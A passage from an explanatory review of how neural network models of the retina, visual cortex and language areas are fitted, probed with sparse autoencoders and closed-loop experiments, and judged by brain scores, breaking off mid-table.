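Ebert, Buffet and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal pattern recognition in retinal ganglion cells*, carried out such an experiment in mice rather than salamanders. They exposed isolated retinas to series of 12 dark flashes at rates from 6 to 16 per second. Many ON ganglion cells fired after the series ended, and in 40 of them the timing of the burst shifted with the flash rate, with a slope of at least 0.7.

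The researchers then added strychnine, which blocks the inhibitory transmitter glycine. Amacrine cells are the main source of glycine in the retina. The review *The mysterious middlemen making your vision pop* (Calbiague-Garcia, Varro and colleagues, 2025) reports that mice have about 60 types of amacrine cell, that more than half of these use a different transmitter, GABA, and that the role of most types is unknown. Strychnine therefore silences one large group of amacrine cells, so the experiment doesn't show which type matters. In the 12 cells that Ebert and colleagues analysed, the burst remained but its timing no longer depended on the flash rate. The average slope fell from 1.13 to 0.07.

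To explain this, they built a circuit model in which the ganglion cell receives ON excitation, slightly slower ON inhibition and inhibition from an OFF amacrine cell that uses glycine. The first two inputs produce a burst when the dark flashes stop. The third delays it, and the length of the delay depends on how strong the inhibition is. The model makes that strength depend on the flash rate by using a depressing synapse, one that weakens with use because it runs short of vesicles, the packets that hold the transmitter. The fraction of vesicles available, n, follows the equation

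dn/dt = k(1 − n) − un

where k is the rate at which the synapse replaces vesicles and u is the rate at which the amacrine cell's activity uses them up. If u were constant, n would settle at k/(k + u). Fast flashes use up more vesicles and cut the inhibition by about 30 per cent, so the burst comes early. Slow flashes cut it by only about 10 per cent, so the burst comes late.

The table shows how the slope changed in the retina and in the model:

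| Change | Slope in the mouse retina | Slope in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Block glycine, or remove the glycine cell from the model | 1.13 → 0.07 | 1.13 → 0.30 |
| Keep the synapse at full strength | No method exists | 1.13 → 0.31 |
| Show 5 flashes instead of 12 | 0.84 → 0.69 | 1.13 → 0.63 |
| Brighten the gaps so that average light is the same at every rate | 0.89 → 0.74 | Shift remains |
| Make each flash last half the interval | 0.89 → −0.13 | Shift disappears |

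The strychnine result is strong evidence that inhibition by glycine sets the timing, but the evidence that the synapse must be depressing is weaker. Ebert and colleagues adjusted the vesicle equation by hand to give a slope of 1, so the model was guaranteed to reproduce the basic effect. Its prediction for 5 flashes was a real test, and the slope did fall, but by less than predicted. The delays at individual flash rates did not differ significantly between 5 and 12 flashes once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. They acknowledge that nobody can yet remove a synapse's depression without also changing its strength.

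### Could a network without such synapses be right?

The salamander network has fixed weights, so none of its connections can weaken with use. Ebert and colleagues doubt its explanation for two reasons. They could not tell whether the network's slope was correct, and an explanation based on two excitatory pathways does not fit the effect of strychnine. The slopes of the model ganglion cells in the 2023 paper cluster around 1, which largely resolves the first doubt.

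The second doubt is harder to assess. Each first-layer filter summarises everything that happens between the photoreceptors and its unit, which could include inhibition by amacrine cells. If glycine helps give type 2 its long tail, strychnine would change the filter and could abolish the shift. Ebert and colleagues suggest that the network's units mix the properties of bipolar and amacrine cells. But then the network can't be used to predict the effect of strychnine until someone specifies which part of each filter depends on glycine.

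The simulation with a fixed synapse also doesn't rule out the network. When Ebert and colleagues held the synapse at full strength, their model became equivalent to a single filter followed by a threshold. The result therefore shows the advantage of synaptic depression over an LN model, but not over the salamander network, which has several filters with separate thresholds.

The experiment with 5 and 12 flashes is stronger evidence against the network. The network's output depends only on the last 400 milliseconds. At 10 flashes per second, that window contains four flashes, so the network must produce the same burst after 5 flashes as after 12. In the mouse, the burst at that rate was significantly smaller after 5 flashes than after 12 (p = 0.001). This network therefore cannot be a complete model of the mouse's response, although one with fixed weights and longer filters might be.

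The result with brightened gaps is also evidence against the 2019 mechanism. Type 2 responds more to fast flashes because its long tail adds up more darkness. If the average light level is the same at every flash rate, the tail should add up about the same amount of darkness, and most of the shift should disappear. In the mouse, most of the shift remained. This argument is approximate because it depends on the exact shape of the filter, but running the salamander network on the same stimulus would show what the network predicts.

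So the network probably has the wrong mechanism for the mouse, but whether it has the right one for the salamander is still unknown. An earlier study, mostly in salamanders, found that blocking amacrine cells did not eliminate the burst, but it did not test whether the burst's timing still followed the flash rate. The strychnine experiment would have to be repeated in salamanders to find out.

In both explanations, the flash rate changes the balance between signals that make the burst earlier and signals that make it later. This could be the correct functional explanation even if the network is wrong about which cells and synapses are responsible.

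We cannot decide between these possibilities from the model's accurate predictions. McIntosh and colleagues added a recurrent layer with a ten-second memory to the earlier network. The recurrent version predicted responses to natural scenes about as well as the version without that layer, but only the recurrent version adapted over several seconds to a change in contrast. Leaving out a slow process that the retina is known to have therefore barely affected prediction scores for natural scenes, and a missing depressing synapse could be just as hard to detect.

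Predictions about which stimuli a cell prefers suffer less from this problem, because they require only the right relation between input and output. In *A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes*, Höfling, Szatko and colleagues (2024) trained a network on the responses of mouse ganglion cells to natural films, then used it to search for the stimulus that would most excite each cell type. For one type whose function was disputed, the network predicted a preference for a change from green to ultraviolet light, as happens when the view moves from the ground to the sky. Recordings from real cells confirmed this preference. The network's predictions had an average correlation of only 0.48 with the recorded responses, so a network can lead to a discovery like this without being close to the noise ceiling.

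### Groups of units that act together

Scores for single cell types do not show which units regularly work together. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) looks for such groups with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a long list of numbers as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Suppose four units have the scores (3, 3, 0, 0) at one moment, (0, 0, 2, 2) at another and (3, 3, 2, 2) at a third. If the dictionary contains the items (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), the first set of scores is three times the first item, the second is twice the second item, and the third is the sum of the other two sets.

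The autoencoder has to learn the dictionary, D. Its encoder turns the scores c into a list of amounts z, one for each dictionary item, and sets every amount below a threshold to zero. Multiplying D by z gives a reconstruction, Dz, and training reduces the squared error ‖c − Dz‖². The dictionary usually has more items than there are units (three times as many in the main experiments), but the threshold keeps only a few in use at any moment.

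Researchers usually apply sparse autoencoders to the activity of hidden units. Melander and colleagues apply theirs to the units' attribution scores, which they call contributions, because a unit can be very active without affecting the output. They call the method CODEC and each dictionary item a mode. For layers beyond the first, they had to choose a path for the fade. They fade in the stimulus, as Tanaka and colleagues did, and let the hidden activity follow the resulting curve. The choice makes no difference in the first layer, because activity before the threshold changes in a straight line there.

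They tested the method on a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. For the class "black widow", they found the two modes most closely associated with it and silenced the 2 per cent of channels that mattered most in those modes. The network then largely failed to recognise black widows but still recognised most other things. Across all the classes, modes based on contributions were better than modes based on activity at identifying the channels needed to recognise a class.

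The silencing tests were necessary, even though the paper describes a contribution as a direct causal measure. When units can substitute for one another, their contribution scores do not predict the effect of removing them. For example, suppose an output is the summed activity of two hidden units, capped at 1, and each unit has an activity of 1. Integrated Gradients gives each unit a score of 0.5, but silencing either one leaves the output at 1.

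Melander and colleagues then applied CODEC to three-layer networks of the salamander retina, each of which predicts between 4 and 17 ganglion cells. They needed a single output to explain, so they chose surprisal, which measures how unusual the combined response of all the cells is. They report three main findings:

- Different modes drove the ganglion cells at different times, and the cells fell into three clusters according to which modes drove them. The clusters were very similar whether the analysis used the first or the second layer.
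- A single mode could give several ganglion cells a similar receptive field, meaning the pattern of light to which a cell is most sensitive at that moment.
- When several modes were active together, a cell's receptive field changed with the combination. Sometimes it was the familiar centre with an opposing surround, and sometimes it was a stripe or a more complicated texture.

Physiologists already knew that ganglion cells' receptive fields can change from moment to moment. Based on CODEC, the researchers propose that this happens because different groups of interneurons take over at different times. This is a hypothesis for experiments to test, and the silencing tests that support CODEC were done on the photograph network. The researchers kept only positive contributions, so the modes leave out units that made a response less surprising.

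The retinal networks are a further source of doubt because their connections are fixed, as in the network that Ebert and colleagues questioned. If depressing synapses cause some of the changes in real receptive fields, CODEC will assign those changes to whichever hidden units reproduce the synapses' effects. To test a mode, physiologists would have to identify the interneurons that match its units and silence them while showing the retina a scene in which the mode is active.

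## Networks fitted to visual cortex

Physiologists could compare the retina network's hidden units with interneurons whose place in the circuit they roughly knew. In the visual cortex, they usually record many neurons at once without knowing how those neurons connect. Most work with networks fitted to cortex has therefore started with the narrower question of what each neuron responds to most strongly.

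The recordings discussed here come mainly from areas V1 and V4. V1, the primary visual cortex, is the first cortical stage of vision, and textbooks describe each of its neurons as a detector of edges at a particular angle. V4 is a middle stage of visual processing in monkeys, where neurons respond to curves, textures and combinations of shape and colour. A network fitted to such neurons is called a digital twin if it can stand in for them by predicting their responses to any stimulus.

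### A shared core and a readout for each neuron

In one recording session an animal sees a few thousand images, which is too few to train a deep network for a single neuron. Researchers therefore split the network into two parts. The core is a stack of convolutional layers that turns an image into a list of features at every position, and all the neurons share it. The readout is a small set of weights for each neuron, which combines the core's features at the position where that neuron responds:

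r̂ᵢ = g(wᵢ · φ(x, pᵢ) + bᵢ)

Here x is the image, φ(x, pᵢ) is the list of features at position pᵢ, and wᵢ and bᵢ are the weights and bias of neuron i. The function g keeps the predicted response r̂ᵢ positive. With 2,000 neurons, each image provides 2,000 target values for training the core, and each neuron's own data only have to determine its readout.

Training adjusts the core and the readouts together to reduce

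L = Σ (r̂ − r log r̂)

where r is the recorded response and the sum runs over neurons and images. Each term is smallest when r̂ equals r. This loss comes from the Poisson distribution, and it tolerates larger errors when a neuron fires a lot, because spike counts also vary more then.

### Climbing to a preferred image

Training keeps the images fixed and changes the weights. To find the image a neuron prefers, researchers do the reverse. They fix the weights, start from random noise and repeatedly change the image a little in the direction that raises the predicted response fastest:

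x ← x + η ∂r̂ᵢ/∂x

where η is the step size. This procedure is gradient ascent, and it uses the same gradient that the simplest heat maps display.

Many neurons respond more strongly to the same picture at higher contrast, so the search also needs a limit. Researchers fix the mean brightness x̄ and the contrast c, which is the standard deviation of the P pixel values:

√[(1/P) Σₚ (xₚ − x̄)²] = c

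Suppose a neuron's response to three patches is max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − x₃), where each x is a difference in brightness from mid-grey. Above the threshold the gradient is (2, −1, −1), so gradient ascent brightens the first patch and darkens the other two. The image (2, −1, −1) gives a response of 6 and (4, −2, −2) gives 12, so without a limit on contrast, gradient ascent would continue forever. No image with the same mean and contrast as the first gives more than 6. For a neuron like this, with one filter and one threshold, the preferred image is a picture of the filter. A more complex nonlinear network fitted to a neuron can have a preferred image that matches no single filter. Its response can also have several peaks, and gradient ascent finds only one of them.

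### Showing the images to the same neurons

An image synthesised to excite a neuron in the twin may not excite the real neuron, because the synthesis may exploit an error in the twin. In 2019 a team at Baylor College of Medicine tested such images in mice, using a procedure they named an inception loop. On the first day they showed each of five mice 5,000 different photographs and recorded more than 2,000 V1 neurons per mouse, using a protein that glows when a neuron is active. The twin they fitted overnight reached 78 per cent of the noise ceiling, and they used it to synthesise a preferred image for each of 150 neurons per mouse. Over the following days they showed the mice these images while recording the same neurons.

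Standard models of V1 predict that the best image is a Gabor pattern, a patch of parallel stripes that fades out at its edges. Many of the synthesised images instead contained corners, checkerboards or curved strokes. The team compared them with four alternatives:

| Alternative image | Neurons tested | Responded more to the preferred image | Significantly more | Significantly more to the alternative |
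|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter from a linear version of the twin | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor pattern | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best photograph, cut to the same size and position | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| The same photograph search, shown uncut | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The last three rows come from one mouse, and the photographs were those the twin ranked highest out of 5,000 new ones. The Gabor result is hard to dismiss, because the team searched for the best Gabor separately for each neuron. But they selected neurons with reliable responses and favoured those for which the full twin most outperformed the linear version, so the experiment shows that many mouse V1 neurons prefer something other than a Gabor pattern, but not what proportion do.

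The method also gives only the peak of each neuron's response. Used as linear filters, the preferred images predicted responses to ordinary photographs less accurately than the linear model's filters did.

Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and colleagues at MIT published a similar test in monkeys the same year. Their core was a network trained to recognise objects in more than a million photographs, and they used brain data only to match it to neurons in V4. According to MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test*, the neurons were about 40 per cent more active, on average, for the synthetic images than for natural ones. The researchers could also excite most of the tested neurons individually, with little increase in their neighbours' activity. This is a stricter test, because an image that excites every neuron would fail it.

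The same model was nearly 90 per cent accurate at predicting responses to natural images but only about 54 per cent accurate for synthetic ones. It could still be used to control neurons with synthetic images, because gradient ascent works as long as the predicted response rises where the real one does, even if the predicted value is wrong. Successful control of a neuron is therefore weaker evidence for a model than it first appears.

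### Which changes a neuron ignores

Two neurons with the same preferred image can differ in how much of it they need. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) looked for the changes each neuron tolerates. For each neuron, they synthesised 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible, pixel by pixel, while each still produced at least 85 per cent of the peak response in the twin.

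They first tried the method on simulated neurons for which they knew the answer. A simulated simple cell responds to stripes in one exact position, and its 20 images were nearly identical. A simulated complex cell responds to the same stripes wherever the light and dark bands fall, and its images differed only in the position of those bands.

Many real neurons needed a fixed, coarse pattern in one part of the receptive field and any piece of a particular fine texture in the other. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance and suggest that it helps the animal detect the edges of objects, where one texture changes to another.

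The researchers then showed the images to eight mice and measured the responses of 500 neurons, chosen because their images varied a lot. On average, the neurons responded 75 per cent as strongly as they did to their preferred image. They responded much less to control images that were just as far from the preferred image, some of them random alterations and others pieces of photographs. The twin therefore correctly predicted which changes the neurons tolerate, but it somewhat overestimated how well they tolerate them, as the shortfall from 85 per cent was statistically reliable.

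The search would have been impractical without a digital twin. Ding and colleagues also ran 41 million crops from photographs through the model, and only 0.006 per cent reached 85 per cent of the peak response. At that rate, an experimenter who showed a mouse 5,000 photographs would expect to find fewer than one such image for a typical neuron.

### One core for many mice

The 2019 digital twins needed a new core for each mouse. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) trained a single core that works for mice it was not fitted to. A foundation model is a network trained on large and varied data so that other researchers can adapt it with little further training.

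The model takes video instead of still images and has four modules. The perspective module uses eye tracking to estimate what the mouse sees on the screen. The modulation module takes in the mouse's running speed and pupil size, which affect activity in visual cortex. The core combines convolutions over space and time with a recurrent part, and the readout works much as before.

Wang and colleagues trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice, with about 66,000 neurons in six visual areas. They then froze it and fitted only the other three modules to each new mouse. For comparison, they trained complete twins on the new mice alone. Their measure was the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, divided by its noise ceiling:

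| Target, in new mice | Natural video needed with the frozen core | Natural video needed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Median correlation of 0.65 on new natural videos | Less than 30 minutes | More than 60 minutes |
| Median correlation of 0.55 on drifting Gabor patterns | 16 minutes | More than 60 minutes |

The second row matters more because the researchers trained no part of the model on Gabor patterns. The frozen core also improved predictions for photographs, flashing dots, moving noise and fields of drifting dots. These comparisons used recordings from living mice, so they are good evidence that the core captured regularities common to mouse visual cortex rather than only the statistics of one type of film.

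The model's normalised correlation of 0.65 means that it explains only about 42 per cent of the variance that a perfect model could explain. Most of the improvement over earlier models came from using more data. Removing the perspective module lowered accuracy by only 2.3 per cent, and removing the modulation module by 2.8 per cent.

### Describing neurons in words

A preferred image still needs interpreting. Someone who sees a neuron's favourite photographs of owls, buttons and car headlights has to guess what they have in common. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, automated the guess for neurons in the V1 and V4 of macaque monkeys, and then tested each description:

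1. A twin predicts each neuron's response to 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet. The researchers keep the 15 photographs with the highest predictions. If the neuron has enough baseline activity for an image to suppress it, they also keep the 15 with the lowest.
2. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a language model that also accepts images, writes a detailed caption for each photograph.
3. The same model reads the captions, without the photographs, and writes a short description of what excites or suppresses the neuron.
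4. It turns the description into several prompts, from which the image generator Imagen 4.0 makes new pictures.
5. A search program rotates, shifts and rescales each picture, and the twin predicts how the neuron would respond.

The third step uses captions instead of photographs because models of this kind are poor at comparing many images at once. The description for one V4 neuron was a prominent, high-contrast shape like an eye. The V1 descriptions mentioned the angle of edges, the fineness of patterns and whether light or dark came first, consistent with what physiologists have long reported.

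A description passed if the neuron's best generated picture had a more extreme predicted response than nearly all the photographs. The researchers ran random photographs through the same search over rotation, position and size as a control. The table gives the percentage of neurons that passed:

| Area and effect | Required response, relative to photographs | Neurons | From the description | From random photographs |
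|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4, exciting | Top 5% | 205 | 96.1 | 8.8 |
| V4, exciting | Top 1% | 205 | 84.4 | 0.0 |
| V4, suppressing | Bottom 5% | 166 | 97.6 | 13.3 |
| V4, suppressing | Bottom 1% | 166 | 78.9 | 0.0 |
| V1, exciting | Top 5% | 438 | 96.1 | 8.1 |
| V1, exciting | Top 1% | 438 | 80.6 | 0.7 |
| V1, suppressing | Bottom 5% | 343 | 56.6 | 23.5 |
| V1, suppressing | Bottom 1% | 343 | 47.8 | 4.0 |

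The descriptions clearly contain information about the neurons, but it is less clear how much. The top 5 per cent of 1.2 million photographs is 60,000 photographs, whereas each description came from the top 15, and Lad and colleagues acknowledge that their pictures may fall well short of those 15. The results also cover only the neurons that the twin predicted well, which were 84 per cent of those recorded in V1 and 52 per cent of those in V4.

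Random photographs are also a lenient control, because even a vague description, such as "round things with strong contrast", might produce pictures that excite many V4 neurons. Pictures made from another neuron's description would be a stricter control. Lad and colleagues provide some indirect evidence of how well the descriptions distinguish between neurons. They measured how similar each pair of neurons was, based on the activity evoked by the photographs that excited each neuron most, and repeated this with the generated pictures. The two sets of similarities correlated at 0.49 in V4 and 0.25 in V1, so the descriptions preserved some of the differences between neurons and lost many others.

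The most important limitation is that the generated pictures were tested only on the twin, never on a monkey. The twin's predictions were used both to select the photographs on which each description was based and to score the pictures made from it. If the twin wrongly predicted that a neuron responds strongly to eyes, the description would mention eyes, the generator would draw them, and the twin would predict a strong response to the result. Lad and colleagues also note that Gemini, Imagen and the V4 twin's core all have training data that overlap heavily with ImageNet, so their outputs may agree for reasons unrelated to the monkey. They cite successful closed-loop tests of similar twins, which make the descriptions credible as hypotheses, and call an experiment in the animal an essential next step.

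### Similar scores with different insides

The twin would be useful for more than finding images if its hidden layers also worked like cortex, but a high prediction score is poor evidence that they do. In a large comparison, Conwell and colleagues (2024) took networks already trained on visual tasks, fitted a mapping from each one to brain responses, and found that very different networks can predict visual cortex about equally well. The mapping may be part of the reason, because a weighted sum of many features can often reproduce the same response even when the features differ, as in the feature fallacy.

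Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, looked for the same problem in twins trained directly on neurons. They built eight twins of mouse V1 from the same recordings of three freely moving mice. The twins differed only in the encoder, the convolutional part that processes each frame, and all eight passed its output to the same type of recurrent layer. The researchers froze each twin and trained simple linear decoders to read visual information out of its hidden units. Two twins with nearly equal prediction scores gave these results:

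| | Original convolutional encoder | SqueezeNet encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with recorded responses | 0.527 | 0.533 |
| Score for detecting a faint target | 0.908 | 0.906 |
| Accuracy at naming one of eight orientations | 0.776 | 0.614 |

The difference in orientation is suggestive, but the SqueezeNet accuracy varied by 0.091 across only three training runs. The researchers also decoded orientation from the encoder, before the recurrent layer, so the twins might differ there and still converge by the time they predict a neuron's response. A decoder can show that the information is present, but not that the twin uses it.

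Across all eight twins, better prediction was associated with better decoding. The correlation was 0.88 for detecting the target, 0.79 for orientation and 0.69 for the direction of moving dots, although the last was not statistically significant.

Lima and colleagues also compared how the twins spread activity over their hidden units. They divided the activity into independent patterns, ranked by how much variance each accounts for, and fitted

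λₖ ∝ k^(−α)

where λₖ is the variance of the k-th pattern. If α is 1, the tenth pattern has a tenth of the variance of the first, and if α is 2, it has a hundredth. Earlier recordings from mouse V1 gave a value close to 1. The twins' values were higher, so a few patterns dominated their activity more than in the brain, but the better a twin predicted, the lower its α (r = −0.81). Prediction and resemblance to cortex are therefore related among these twins. With eight similar designs, nobody can tell yet how far the relation extends.

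### Inside the mouse foundation model

In *Manifolds and Modules*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2025) examined Wang and colleagues' model as physiologists would examine a brain. They presented the model with moving stripes, lines and dots, sampled 2,000 hidden units from each of several layers, and grouped units that responded to the same stimuli with the same time course. They then compared these groups with earlier recordings of mouse retina and V1 responses to the same stimuli.

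The core's early, convolutional layers resembled biological networks least. One group of units responded strongly to everything, a behaviour with no counterpart in the retina. Bertram and colleagues traced these units to the borders of the feature maps, where the network has to fill in values beyond the edge of the image. The group disappeared when they sampled only the central regions. They kept the border units in their main analysis because the artefact spreads to other units in normal use.

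The recurrent part separated the types of stimulus best. Its activity followed a distinct path over time for each type, roughly as in V1, but the paths were simpler than in the animal. The units in the readout module fell into clusters, one for each feature map, with almost no variation inside a cluster, whereas real neurons vary continuously even within a cell type. The model's final output did form a continuous population like the brain's, but by adding up many rigid features in different proportions for each neuron.

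The model's outputs resemble V1 because its last, linear step was fitted to V1 neurons, but the earlier stages need not resemble anything in the animal. Comparing them with the retina has limited value, since Wang and colleagues fitted the model to cortex and never claimed that its early layers were a retina. A mismatch therefore doesn't mean the model failed, but it is a reason not to treat the order of the layers as a map of the visual pathway when trying to infer a circuit from the model.

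### Removing features from a decoder

Sparse autoencoders can also make hidden layers readable by rewriting their activity. Melander and colleagues used this method on contribution scores in the retina networks. *Beyond Black Boxes* (Freeman, Shamash and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the hidden layers of POYO+, which is a decoding model rather than a twin. POYO+ is a transformer, the type of network used in language models, and was trained on recordings from the visual cortex of 256 mice.

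The researchers replaced 64 hidden values with 192 dictionary items, of which only 20 could be active at a time. Accuracy at naming the direction of moving stripes fell from about 45 per cent to just above 40 per cent, where chance was 12.5 per cent. The items were more selective than the original values. A typical item responded to 40 per cent of the combinations of direction and speed, compared with 90 per cent for a typical original value. Removing the items tuned to one direction mainly made that direction harder to decode.

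Some items also distinguished recordings of two types of inhibitory neuron, SST and VIP, although nobody had trained the model to tell them apart. Removing the SST items lowered the accuracy of identifying SST recordings from 0.73 to 0.56 but did not affect the accuracy for VIP recordings. Freeman and colleagues note that some of the remaining items mixed the two types.

These removals show what the decoder relies on, but inferring properties of the neurons from the decoder is unreliable. The researchers found that VIP items had more negative weights for decoding direction than SST items, and thought this reflected the strong directional inhibition known in VIP neurons. But a negative weight in a decoder doesn't necessarily mean inhibition, as the heartbeat channel in Haufe and colleagues' example shows.

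### From a preference to a circuit

A closed-loop experiment can establish a neuron's preference even if the digital twin's internal workings are wrong, because researchers use the twin only to choose images and then measure which ones the living neuron responds to more. The result applies only to the images tested, at the contrast used, and an untested image could always evoke a stronger response. Without the experiment, a preference found in a twin is a prediction, and its reliability depends on how similar the image is to those the researchers have checked.

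Such experiments don't show what mechanism produces the neuron's preference. A V1 neuron that responds most strongly to corners might combine edge detectors in its own layer, receive input that is already selective for corners, or depend on feedback from a later area. Digital twins with different internal mechanisms can reproduce the neuron's responses equally well in all three cases, so this is another example of degeneracy.

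Researchers need anatomical data to draw conclusions about how neurons connect. The MICrONS project recorded neurons in the visual cortex of one mouse and then reconstructed their wiring from electron microscope images. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* reports that neurons with similar responses to natural videos are more likely to connect, both within and between visual areas. Ding and colleagues used the foundation model to estimate how much variation each of the project's neurons tolerates. Neurons in the upper layers of V1 tolerated more variation than the neurons that send them signals.

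That is what one would expect if cortex builds tolerance in steps, by pooling signals from less tolerant neurons, and no one could have inferred it from a twin alone. It is still a correlation between wiring and a property that Ding and colleagues measured in the twin. They cannot check that property in the same neurons, because reconstructing the wiring destroyed the tissue.

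## Language models as predictors of brain activity

Neuroscientists cannot study language in mice or monkeys, and they can rarely record single neurons in people. Much of the evidence comes from fMRI, where each voxel averages over a great many neurons. Nobody can listen to enough speech in a scanner to train a large network from scratch, so researchers use a language model, a network already trained on huge amounts of text, usually to predict the next word. They leave the model unchanged and fit only a mapping from its hidden units to brain activity, which makes the task-trained network part of an encoding model.

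### How researchers calculate a brain score

*Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories* (Antonello, Singh and colleagues, 2024) used the standard procedure. Three people listened to about 20 hours of stories in a scanner, which gave about 33,000 measurements per voxel. The researchers ran the transcripts through two language models, LLaMA and OPT, and saved the activity of one hidden layer for each word. Listeners heard several words in the two seconds between scans, so the researchers resampled the model's activity to match the scans. Blood oxygen lags behind speech, so they predicted each scan from the model's activity 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds earlier.

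For each voxel, they then found the weights w that minimise

Σₜ (yₜ − w · xₜ)² + λ‖w‖²

where yₜ is the voxel's response in scan t and xₜ is the list of predictors. The second term penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly. Without this penalty, a regression with thousands of predictors would fit the noise in the training scans. The brain score is the accuracy of the predictions on stories left out of the fitting, given either as a correlation or as the share of variance explained. Here the average correlation over all voxels was 0.13, and many voxels exceeded 0.7. A model that used only the number of words per scan averaged 0.03.

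### The claim about next-word prediction

In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models on three sets of recordings. In one, people read short passages during fMRI. In another, they read single sentences while electrodes on the brain's surface recorded its activity, and in the last they listened to stories during fMRI. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, who reanalysed these data, list the main results:

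- GPT-2 XL, which reads from left to right and predicts the next word, had the best scores. In one data set it reached 100 per cent of the noise ceiling.
- Models that were better at predicting the next word were also better at predicting the brain.
- Models with random weights, which had never seen any text, did surprisingly well.

Schrimpf and colleagues took the first two results as evidence that prediction "fundamentally shapes the language comprehension mechanisms in the human brain". This fits predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and corrects itself when it is wrong. The third result led them to suggest that the transformer design itself makes a network's computations more like the brain's.

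### Features that are useful for many tasks

Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, reproduced the correlation between next-word prediction and brain scores but doubted that predictive coding explains it. They took 97 representations, mostly hidden layers, from language models, translation models and programs that label parts of speech, and fitted each one to fMRI recordings of five people listening to about five hours of stories. They also measured how well each representation predicted the next word, the other 96 representations, and the hidden activity of a model that translates English into German.

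| What the representation predicts | Correlation with its brain score |
|---|---|
| The next word | 0.847 |
| The other representations | 0.864 |
| The hidden activity of an English-to-German translator | 0.780 |

The 2021 study's reasoning, applied to the last row, would suggest that the brain processes English to translate it into German, although none of the listeners spoke fluent German. Antonello and Huth think all three rows have the same explanation. Some representations contain many kinds of information about language, which helps with almost any task, including predicting a voxel's activity. Training a network to predict the next word is one way to produce such a representation.

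They then compared the layers of a single model. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, and the later ones are generally better at predicting the next word, but the ninth has the best brain score. The twelfth might still predict some brain activity that the ninth misses, which would be enough to support predictive coding. To check, they used variance partitioning, which requires fitting an encoding model with feature set A, another with set B and a third with both. Suppose A explains 20 per cent of the variance, B explains 18 per cent and the two together explain 22 per cent:

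- Only A can explain 22 − 18 = 4 per cent.
- Only B can explain 22 − 20 = 2 per cent.
- Either set can explain the remaining 20 + 18 − 22 = 16 per cent.

The twelfth layer made no unique contribution to explaining the recorded activity anywhere in the cortex, although the ninth layer did. The twelfth layer's average contribution was slightly negative because adding its features made the combined model slightly less accurate on new data.

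This is evidence against the idea that the brain represents upcoming words in the form that GPT-2 outputs. It is weaker evidence against prediction in general, because the ninth layer also contains information about the next word. Antonello and Huth accept that the brain might predict concepts instead of words, or that fMRI might be too slow and coarse to detect predictions. They conclude only that brain scores do not support predictive coding.

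The same difficulty arises with a different measurement. When people hear four-word sentences at four words per second, their brain activity has a rhythm of one cycle per second, the rate of the sentences. Ten Oever, Kaushik and Martin (2022) report in *Inferring the nature of linguistic computations in the brain* that a network trained to analyse grammar reproduces this rhythm. However, lists of numbers that represent single words and contain no explicit sentence structure also reproduce it.

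### Sentences from the same passage

In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) asked whether the scores on the 2021 data depended much on language. Schrimpf and colleagues had assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random (shuffled splits), so a test sentence could have neighbours from the same passage in the training set. Brain activity at nearby moments tends to be similar, partly for reasons unrelated to the text, so a regression can score well just by predicting activity close to that of the neighbours.

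To find out how well, Feghhi and colleagues built a model that contains no information about words. It gives each sentence a list of numbers that overlaps with the lists for nearby sentences in the same passage, but not with any others. For two passages of two sentences, the lists might be:

| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Passage 1 | (1, 0.5, 0, 0) | (0.5, 1, 0, 0) |
| Passage 2 | (0, 0, 1, 0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5, 1) |

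If the training set includes sentence 1 of the first passage, the regression links the first two numbers to the brain's response to that sentence, and so predicts a similar response to sentence 2. With a contiguous split, which holds out whole passages, those two numbers are zero throughout training, so the regression learns nothing from them and the model's score is zero.

With shuffled splits, this wordless model beat GPT-2 XL in both of the experiments that used passages. To measure how much of a language model's score a simpler model can account for, the researchers calculated

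Ω = 1 − [R²(simple + language) − R²(simple)] / R²(language)

In the earlier example, if set A were the language model and set B the simple model, Ω would be 1 − (22 − 18)/20, or 80 per cent. In the two passage experiments, the wordless model accounted for 81.5 and 62.7 per cent of GPT-2 XL's score. Hadidi and colleagues later estimated the figure at more than half for the electrode recordings and nearly 100 per cent for the stories.

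Some of this overlap may still come from language, because sentences in a passage share a topic. Researchers have also defended shuffled splits, arguing that they let the training set cover more topics. Hadidi and colleagues reply that the data contain several passages on each topic, so researchers can hold out a whole passage and still train on others about the same topic.

The type of split also changed which models and layers had the highest brain scores. For the passages, the best layers of GPT-2 XL were the early and late ones with shuffled splits and the middle ones with contiguous splits. When Hadidi and colleagues repeated the comparison of models with contiguous splits, left-to-right transformers no longer consistently beat those that read in both directions. The correlation between next-word prediction and brain scores held only if they included two sets of static word vectors,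 which give a word the same list of numbers in every sentence. Among the 34 models that use context, the correlation was not significant in any of the three data sets. The main evidence for the 2021 claim therefore depended on how the researchers had divided the data.

The ranking also depends on how researchers combine the activity for several words into one list per scan. On the passages, left-to-right models did significantly better than two-way models in 51.1 per cent of comparisons using only the activity at the last word or punctuation mark, but in less than 10 per cent with the sum or average over the sentence.

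### Length, position and single words

GPT-2 XL still predicted responses to passages that the researchers had held out whole, but it explained only 3.2 and 3.7 per cent of the variance in the two experiments. Feghhi and colleagues added simple features one group at a time and calculated Ω:

| Simple features, added in turn | 96 passages, 9 people | 72 passages, 6 people |
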